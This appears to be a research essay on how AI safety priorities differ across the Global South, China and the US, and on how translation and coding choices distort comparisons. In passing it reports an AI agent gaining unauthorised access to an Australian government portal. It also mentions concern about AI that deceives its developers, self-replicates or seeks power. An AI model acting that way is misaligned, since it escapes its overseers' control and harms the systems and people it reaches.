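An AFP article in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described the summit declaration's tone as cautious on safety risks, from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens. The declaration mentions none of those three. A researcher who coded the article instead of the declaration could attribute concerns to the signatories that the declaration doesn't mention.

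The table compares the declaration with the two earlier texts.

| Concern | African Union | BRICS | AI Impact Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to AI | Listed risk | Main theme | Main theme, but as an aim |
| Foreign influence or dependence | Listed risk | Prominent | Absent |
| Local languages | Threatened by English-language models | Should be in training data | Absent |
| Jobs | Listed risk | Risk and opportunity | Retraining only |
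| Disinformation | Listed risk | Risk | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | In the safety section | One of the examples of misuse | Security in general |
| AGI | Not a listed risk | Fear of concentrated power | Absent |
| Autonomous weapons | Short passage | Excluded | Absent |

The last column reflects what governments from many regions agreed to sign, so it should not be read as the view of the Global South. Of the 87 countries on the list published with the declaration, 27 are EU members and only 12 are African. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom also signed, while Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and international organisations. To get so many governments to sign, the text had to leave out anything an important signatory would not accept.

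The India AI Impact Summit declaration does not mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). Seven months earlier, BRICS leaders, including India's, had promised to help put both into operation, and India probably had not lost interest so quickly. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that the United States endorsed the declaration despite opposing formal global structures for governing AI. Leaving out the UN bodies may have made that endorsement easier, though this is only an inference from the two texts.

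### Laws, drafts and guidance

National texts add concerns that broad declarations leave out. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, including social scoring by public authorities. It also requires developers to pay creators whose work they use for training, turning the BRICS concern about "exploitative data extraction" into a specific duty. In contrast, the 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is voluntary and gives companies seven principles, including "security and safety".

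Africa has less binding AI law, but governments there are drafting more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in its sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries. A comparison of enacted laws would miss this work. Including drafts could mean counting duties that never take effect, because governments can weaken or withdraw a draft, as South Africa did with its draft policy.

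### English as an official language

English is an official language in India, Kenya and Nigeria, so language alone cannot explain why the early reviews of ethics guidelines contained almost nothing from those countries.

The negotiation of the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is further evidence against a purely linguistic explanation. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council took part. Five were Latin American, the rest were wealthy, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana, where English is an official language, joined the treaty committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Latin American governments, which work mainly in Spanish or Portuguese, had more influence on this treaty than English-speaking African ones. A language barrier would produce the opposite result, though one treaty is a small sample.

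Shortages of money and diplomatic staff are probably part of the reason English-language comparisons miss AI safety priorities from the Global South. The African Union acknowledges that African countries take only a limited part in international talks on AI, peace and security, and that Africa invests very little in AI research. Another reason is that some comparisons use coding schemes that cover only frontier risk.

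Language still limits who can read some policies and criticism. The African Union's Arabic-language website offers its AI strategy in English and French, so an Arabic speaker in Egypt or Sudan may have to read an African policy in a European language. Latin American criticism of the India summit reached English readers partly through volunteers and partner groups. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation, works in Spanish, and another network supplied the English translation of its *AI Impact Summit* (2026).

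English documents from a multilingual country also come mainly from people who work in English. A ministry in Nairobi may publish everything in English while farmers and market traders discuss AI in Swahili or Kikuyu, if they discuss it at all. The ministry's strategy would show the government's priorities, but not necessarily those of the farmers and traders.

The sceptics who blame power or thin documents are therefore more convincing about Kenya, India and Nigeria. Translation would probably add more for Senegal, Morocco or Mozambique, whose governments work mainly in French, Arabic or Portuguese. Combining all six countries in one comparison would obscure this difference.

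### Autonomous weapons

Many Global South governments have taken a clear position on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Researchers who study civilian AI policy are unlikely to come across this position. BRICS leaders limited their statement on AI to non-military uses, and the EU's AI Act, on which many comparisons model their categories, also excludes military systems.

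In a short passage on the subject, the African Union warns that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading one side to raise its threat level. The other side would respond in kind, and the false prediction could help cause a real war. The African Union calls for an expert group on AI and peace, and for more African participation in international talks. The danger is immediate for some African countries. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that armed forces increasingly use autonomous weapons, especially drones, in conflicts that include African civil wars.

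Regional groups had called for a legally binding treaty well before the strategy appeared. Latin American and Caribbean states did so at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community followed with its own declaration that September, and West African states issued another in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

These governments want people to keep control over the use of force. That resembles the concern about loss of control, so a coder might put the two in the same category. But an army that deploys an autonomous weapon has chosen to give up a decision, whereas loss of control usually happens against people's wishes, and separate codes would preserve that difference.

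Votes in the UN General Assembly show how widely governments share the concern about autonomous weapons. The first resolution on them passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour and four against, from Belarus, India, Mali and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports even broader support for another resolution. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to little. Support for a treaty is better evidence of a priority because a treaty would restrict what a government's own forces could do.

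The strongest test so far came in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding agreement. Pakistan told delegates that their decision would determine whether the convention remained credible.

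A Stop Killer Robots headline reads *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same number of states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. Some of the 98 may therefore have been willing to negotiate without being committed to a treaty.

The conference did not agree to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate became weaker over five days.

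| When | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to clarify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

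Løvold edits a newsletter that favours a treaty, but other accounts agree that an expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and that governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The summary of Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia alone. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate.

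The final mandate contains neither "negotiate" nor "prohibitions", although a clear majority of member states had backed negotiations at the start of the week. A researcher comparing only adopted texts would conclude that the states had no strong common view. Better translation would not correct this error, because the convention's rules let one or two powerful states remove a priority from the final document. To find what was removed, the researcher would also have to collect governments' statements and earlier drafts.

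### Differences within the Global South

Treating these countries as a bloc would hide disagreements among them. In 2023, India voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that most other developing countries supported.

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, sort countries into four types by what each can do and what each wants. They assess what a country can do by looking at its infrastructure, research, investment, skills and regulatory capacity, and what it wants by looking at its national strategies, draft laws, budgets and international partnerships.

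| Type | Examples | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Use AI for development goals |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN | Adapt outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Seek technological and regulatory independence |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Work through regional and UN frameworks |

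Cai and Guan treat capability as the main cause of these differences, because a government can choose only among policies it has the means to carry out. They conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a third power in AI governance soon, and expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

This explanation affects how researchers should interpret a lack of rules. A small island state with no rules on testing advanced models may not care about the danger, or it may have nobody who could write and enforce them. Its documents look the same in both cases, but a researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether the government supports such rules in regional or UN talks, where it can share the work with others.

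The types describe civilian policy and work less well for weapons, since a country's position on one AI issue is a poor guide to its position on another. Cai and Guan place the Caribbean among the countries that rely heavily on templates from other bodies, but the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration on autonomous weapons before West African states did. India and Brazil belong to the same type, yet Brazil helped lead the campaign for a treaty on these weapons and India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on them.

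A UN vote on civilian AI supports the main argument. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU had objected. The Group of 77, the UN's main coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members. Even if every vote in favour came from that group, about 50 of its members did not support the draft. Some may have been absent, but a united bloc would have won by a much larger margin.

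The report from Fudan, a Chinese university, presents China's approach as a source of alternatives for developing countries, which fits the Chinese government's diplomacy. That is a reason to be careful with the report's policy advice, but less of a reason to doubt the claim that the Global South is divided, which would be inconvenient for any government hoping to lead it. Cai and Guan also criticise "Southern romanticism", by which they mean celebrating developing countries' right to speak while ignoring their conflicting interests.

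A single score for the Global South can fail to describe any of its members. Suppose dependence on foreign technology is a top priority in 8 of 10 sovereignty-shaping countries and in 4 of 40 development-first ones. The combined figure is 12 of 50, or 24%, which is far below the first group's 80% and more than twice the second group's 10%. Reporting each country or each type separately would avoid this error.

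### Whether development counts as safety

The India summit made an older disagreement public. Brookings described the summit as a shift in main focus from "AI safety" to adoption and development. Some people in the Global South welcomed this. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) calls the earlier summits' agendas narrow, and approves of treating AI as both a source of risk and a way to reduce digital divides. The institute still asks what the declaration will do for governance led by the Global South.

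Other critics thought the new agenda neglected people AI already harms. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty International thought the summit failed to address human rights risks. Amnesty pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, and argued that voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules. Derechos Digitales questioned what "welfare" meant in the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, happiness of all". *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) records complaints that corporations had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society, although India counted 600,000 participants.

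Many of the summit's critics worried about surveillance and corporate power, and some of these critics came from the Global South. So the dispute is not simply between rich countries that fear advanced AI and poor ones that want to use it.

One argument for counting development as safety is that dependence on foreign AI can harm people. A country that depends on one foreign company for the AI in its hospitals could lose the service because of a price rise, a sanction or a change of strategy, and patients would suffer as they would from a technical failure. A country also needs skills and computers to protect itself, because a government that can't test a foreign model has to trust its developer. Cai and Guan put Africa's total at about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the number in the United States. They argue that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases,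 build datasets and obtain computing power.

The argument against counting economic policies as safety measures is that "safety" would lose its meaning. Almost any economic policy prevents some harm, since poverty kills people. If a subsidy for AI start-ups counted as a safety measure, a government could claim a strong record on safety without testing any models. Faster adoption can also conflict with safety, because a ministry that wants AI in every clinic by next year has a reason not to ask for lengthy tests.

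Researchers can decide whether a concern counts as AI safety by asking what causes the harm. Job losses, disinformation and surveillance are harms from the use of AI systems, so they count under an ordinary definition of safety. Dependence on foreign AI systems counts if a document describes how losing access to them or misusing them would hurt people. A missed opportunity, such as slower growth because farmers lack AI advice, is a development priority. Researchers should still report it under a separate heading, because the government may rank it above everything else.

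The African Union's strategy roughly follows this distinction. It lists disinformation as a risk and the lack of computers as an inhibitor, so a researcher who called the lack of computers a safety priority would be going further than the strategy does. At least eight of its ten listed risks are harms from AI or from the way people build and use it. Only the AI divide and the gender gap are largely about access. Some readers may not consider intellectual property infringement serious enough to be a safety issue, but most of the listed risks would count as safety issues even under a fairly strict definition.

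The definition of safety matters much more for the New Delhi declaration, which consists almost entirely of development aims. If those aims count as safety, the declaration is a broad safety agreement among some ninety governments and organisations; otherwise, only one short passage, on security, concerns safety.

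## Priorities of companies, scientists, workers and civil society

Only governments pass laws and adopt national strategies, so a corpus of those documents includes the priorities of companies, scientists, workers and campaigners only where a government has taken them up, and usually omits demands that officials rejected. This is true in any language, so a collection of statutes leaves out Kenyan content moderators who publish in English as well as Brazilian ones who publish in Portuguese.

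Researchers who extend the corpus beyond governments find fewer texts in English. Foreign ministries often publish their own English versions, and translation projects such as CSET's mostly choose official texts. Large companies and famous scientists can afford translators, but small unions rarely can, so English readers hear from those companies and scientists far more easily than from the workers who label the companies' data.

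### Safety commitments by Chinese companies

In 2023, Chinese companies still preferred general statements on AI ethics, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), endorsed more specific AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with the think tank CAICT, launched the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes them as Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety until then.

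In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, explain their models' limits, and study frontier risks. The last promise covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but the companies do not say what they would do if they found any.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, including when they might not deploy a model. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

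Singer found some identical wording in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul signatories concentrated on red lines, levels of risk a company should not exceed. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government was trying to encourage AI development.

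| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | AI Industry Alliance and CAICT |
| Chinese signatories | 1, later 3 | 17, later 22 |
| Main promise | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Set up safety teams, testing and security measures |
| Public evidence of progress | Companies' published frameworks | Short summaries of 43 common practices |

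CAICT asked the Chinese signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on topics including their safety teams and test data. The results appeared on a public website that July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes them as relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies. Readers still could not tell how far a company such as DeepSeek had carried out its promises.

The companies' commitments also changed that month. The new version added promises on assessing misuse in high-risk situations and on international cooperation, but dropped the references to agents and robots. Its English title became "Security and Safety Commitments", which gives both meanings of *anquan*. Sources disagree about who supported it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, while Concordia AI reports that five new companies joined the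 original 17, which included DeepSeek.

Companies have made uneven progress on the Seoul commitments too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which signed the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, but Z.ai and the French company Mistral have not. In late 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines for dangers such as self-replication and deception, and the two organisations tested 18 models against them.

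A comparison can miss the Chinese pledge even when it includes the companies that signed it. None of the five indicators for voluntary commitments in the Future of Life Institute's index covers the pledge, so DeepSeek appears to have made no commitments. Adding the pledge might not raise DeepSeek's grade much, since outsiders can check so little of it, but readers would at least know it exists.

The pledge is also hard to search for in English because AGORA's copy lists the signatories by literal translations of their legal names. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything", so a search of the text for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. The pledge has still received some attention in English-language work. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, reports that the latest International AI Safety Report highlighted it.

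### How much company statements reveal

Companies have a reason to advertise their concern for safety. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached a red line. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when they were new but said they would need formal regulation to support them.

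Company pledges in China may reveal more about the government than about the companies. The industry ministry guides the AI Industry Alliance, and two of the 17 original signatories are state-owned telecoms groups. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and an earlier industry pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The current commitments could likewise be an early sign of regulation, so they are worth collecting even if the executives who signed them had little interest in safety.

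Statements that go beyond what a company needs to say are better evidence of its leaders' own views. In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute found no signatures from leaders of the other eight companies. Z.ai has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so Zhang's concern may be sincere but have had little effect on the company.

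Independent tests would help researchers compare companies' promises with their products, but CAICT withholds most of the names. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it prevents this comparison.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

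The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists and policy experts, mainly from China, North America and Europe. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Each meeting has produced a joint statement.

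| Meeting | Main concern | A central proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Ban systems that replicate themselves or seek power |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Agree on how to respond to AI emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Set red lines that outsiders can verify |
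| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Require tests before release |

The signatories are less independent of government and industry than the word "scientists" implies. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' website, lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as well as Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research. Two CAICT employees signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. No affiliation listed for the first four meetings is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The organisers choose whom to invite, so the statements cannot show how common fear of losing control of AI is among scientists.

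Another initiative from April 2026, on the role of scientific associations, asks AI developers to serve humanity's common well-being and respect differences between countries' social systems and development paths, according to China Daily. The London statement shows Chinese scientists worrying about attacks, while this initiative shows them mainly promoting cooperation and development, so a researcher who collected only one would miss the other priority.

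Language is a minor obstacle for IDAIS. Its website offers the first four statements in English and Chinese, and AGORA holds an English copy of the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from IDAIS's Venice meeting. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement's English original below the official Chinese translation, which differs from it in several places.

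| English original | Official Chinese version, translated back |
|---|---|
| "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| Some damage is "now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| Non-state actors are non-governmental groups and individuals able and willing to misuse AI | Non-state actors are groups and individuals without government authorisation |

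The Chinese version gives an amount of money about a tenth of the English figure and a number of deaths about ten times higher. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese groups large numbers in ten-thousands instead of thousands, and translators can easily misplace a zero.

The definition of "non-state actor" matters because a private hacking group that works for a government could count as one in English but not in Chinese. Governments often accuse one another of sponsoring such groups, so readers of the two versions could disagree about which attacks the scientists want to prevent. Researchers who work in only one language would not notice this difference.

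### Data workers

In May 2024, 97 Kenyans who labelled data or moderated content for American technology companies wrote an open letter to President Biden. They described watching murder, rape and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day, and many earned less than $2 an hour. They asked the US government to make American companies obey labour law and respect the right to join a union, and to protect workers in its trade talks with Kenya.

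Moderators' unions from countries including Kenya, the Philippines and Colombia formed a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. With UNI Global Union, an international federation, they have called for limits on exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas, mental health care, living wages and the right to organise. These demands concern the safety of people who build AI or keep it usable. Many coding schemes would leave out these demands because, like the African Union's list of risks, they include only one labour issue, the jobs that AI might replace.

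The Kenyans wrote their letter in English, but many data workers in Latin America speak Spanish or Portuguese. Many also work alone through online platforms and have no shared workplace where they could organise. Some have therefore told their stories through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers investigate their own working conditions. These accounts describe problems that no union has written down, but they come from only a few people.

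China also has many data labellers, but Chinese law requires every union to belong to the official national federation. An independent union like those in Nairobi would be illegal, so the lack of a similar list of demands from China is no evidence that its workers are content. Chinese scientists have more room to speak about AI risks than workers have to speak about labour conditions, and the *People's Daily* has published Zeng Yi's views on superintelligence. To study labour conditions in China, researchers would need confidential interviews, court records or workers' online posts, some of which may disappear.

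### Civil society and Indigenous groups

AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state have signed a declaration that calls for AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders, published a Chinese version. The signatories warn of mass surveillance, weapons that use commercial AI, and data centres that consume scarce water in dry regions. A statement published by Access Now, a digital rights group, calls on companies to refuse contracts if they cannot prevent or reduce the risk of abuses in war. Both groups have international networks, so their positions are much easier to find than those of a local association.

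Indigenous groups are concerned more specifically with who controls the data about their people and languages. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published its CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under these principles, permission from each individual is not enough, because a language or traditional story belongs to a community.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition tools. It has refused to give the recordings to outside technology companies. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio, Te Hiku's researchers objected that OpenAI had taken the language from the web without its speakers' consent.

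A coder could easily misread this position. Many governments want AI to work in more languages, and coders might record that aim as "linguistic diversity". Te Hiku also wants AI that works in Māori, but not if it means losing control over the recordings. Filing its objections under linguistic diversity could make it appear to support data collection that it opposes. "Privacy" would fit poorly too, because that category usually concerns protecting individuals.

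### Public opinion in many countries

Surveys reach people who belong to no organisation and would never publish a statement. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries, including about 28,000 people outside the United States. Interviewers asked in local languages whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

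Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, so many Kenyan and Indian answers probably reflect a vague impression.

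For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The survey was online, so in poorer countries it probably reached a more urban and educated group than Pew's face-to-face interviews did. About 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation, so trust in AI does not imply opposition to regulating it.

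Neither result is enough to rank people's fears. A Kenyan farmer and an American programmer could both tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the farmer because of fraud and the programmer because of unemployment. To find missing priorities, a survey would have to ask people what worries them before showing them a list, because the list would limit their answers, as a coding scheme does.

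Translation can also change survey answers. "Concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to real worry, and another language may have no word with the same range. Suppose 35% of people in a country would choose "more concerned than excited" in English, but the translated word sounds closer to "afraid". If a fifth of them choose "equally concerned and excited" instead, the result falls to 28%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. In Chinese, any question about AI *anquan* would also be ambiguous, because the word can mean either safety or security.

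Survey teams often have a second translator put the questions back into English to catch such problems. This reveals clear mistakes but can miss differences in tone, because a stronger word may still come back as "concerned". A better check is to give bilingual people the question in one language or the other at random and compare the two groups. People in some countries also tend to choose the middle option more often, whatever the language. A gap of a few points between two countries is therefore weak evidence of a difference in opinion, but translation alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between the United States and South Korea.

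## Effects on international talks and agreements

When governments read each other's statements on AI, they can see false agreement where they use the same words for different things, or false conflict where they use different words for the same thing.

The American and Chinese governments both say that AI should stay under human control. An American engineer may mean that operators can shut a model down. A Chinese official may also mean that the state can control what the model tells the public. If the two governments sign a commitment to human control, each could later accuse the other of breaking it. A false conflict does harm earlier, during negotiations. If American officials think a Chinese proposal about *anquan* is about national security, they may drop a subject that both sides wanted to discuss.

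### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The United States sent technical experts who expected to discuss the risks of advanced models, while China sent mainly foreign policy officials who expected to discuss relations between the two countries. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

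The two governments published separate official summaries of the meeting. The Americans recorded their concern about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese recorded a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

The agreement between China and the United States to discuss AI risks looks like a false one, because the two governments then prepared for different subjects. The Chinese standards committee TC260 later listed foreign export controls among the risks to AI supply chains. A Chinese diplomat who raised them in Geneva may therefore have thought they were on the agenda, while an American engineer would probably have thought the diplomat was changing the subject.

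Misunderstanding explains only part of what happened. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over export controls, and the Chinese delegates knew this when they raised the subject. China may have sent diplomats to protest the controls. If the two sides had exchanged a detailed agenda and lists of participants, the experts might have had someone to talk to, but the dispute over chips would have remained.

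### Two announcements in September 2026

Official talks on AI resumed under President Donald Trump. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new consultation channels announced there would achieve. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced a deal.

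ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two English texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
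| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so a reader who assumes that meaning could wrongly conclude that the Americans had agreed to discuss future systems while the Chinese had agreed to discuss present ones.

It is also easy to overstate how far the two sides agree. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), its spokesperson says that China "respects their choice of the term". The Chinese text on Qiushi's website likewise says that China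 respects the American 提法, or formulation, which is different from adopting it.

Later Chinese documents fit the ministry's answer. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the White House talks on 24 September, Trump calls AI 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term. In the Chinese readout of the leaders' next meeting, in November, Trump calls it 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), while Xi still uses 人工智能. Chinese officials had accepted the new term as a translation of Trump's words but had not adopted it themselves. A researcher who searched the November readout only for 人工智能 would miss Trump's call for cooperation on the technology.

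At a press conference on 28 September, which Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported, a reporter also asked whether China had moved towards the American position. The reporter contrasted China's broad approach, including ethical rules and human control, with the narrower American interest in safety and warnings, and thought the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. Someone who compared only the two announcements would see almost complete agreement and miss this difference.

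### What counts as an incident

The word "incident" is a bigger problem than "super intelligence", because both governments used it and neither defined it. The original American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The sentences announcing the channel contain no such limit. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose.

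The table applies three possible definitions to four events. The ship and the government website come from news reports, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Event | Involves AI beyond human ability | Involves any AI | Involves AI and threatens national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrongly reports that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into a third country's government website | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
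| A fake video of a Chinese leader causes unrest | No | Yes | Yes for China, unclear for the US |
| A self-driving taxi injures a pedestrian | No | Yes | No |

If "SI" means AI, the American and Chinese wordings both match the middle column. That definition is too broad to use, because it would require an alert for every taxi accident. The literal meaning of superintelligence would exclude all or nearly all of these events. Officials probably want something close to the last column, but they are also most likely to disagree about that definition.

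Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What Did China and the US Actually Discuss on AI?"), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan, retells a CNN story about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. During the conflict with Iran in spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study the ship. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

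Wang suggests that this episode led to the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. The dates are weak evidence, since Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters had reported plans for an official AI dialogue on 21 July. The story is still a good test of any definition, because the danger came from an ordinary chatbot and from people who believed it.

ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Neither the United States nor China was the victim, so it is unclear whether American officials would have to tell China about a similar case. Chinese officials might want to know, since the same agent could attack a Chinese website next, but American officials might hesitate to reveal a weakness in an American model.

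China's minister of state security has warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest, so Chinese officials might well report such a video. American officials could see the alert as a request to help control political speech. Each government could then follow the agreement as it understood it and still think the other was misusing the channel.

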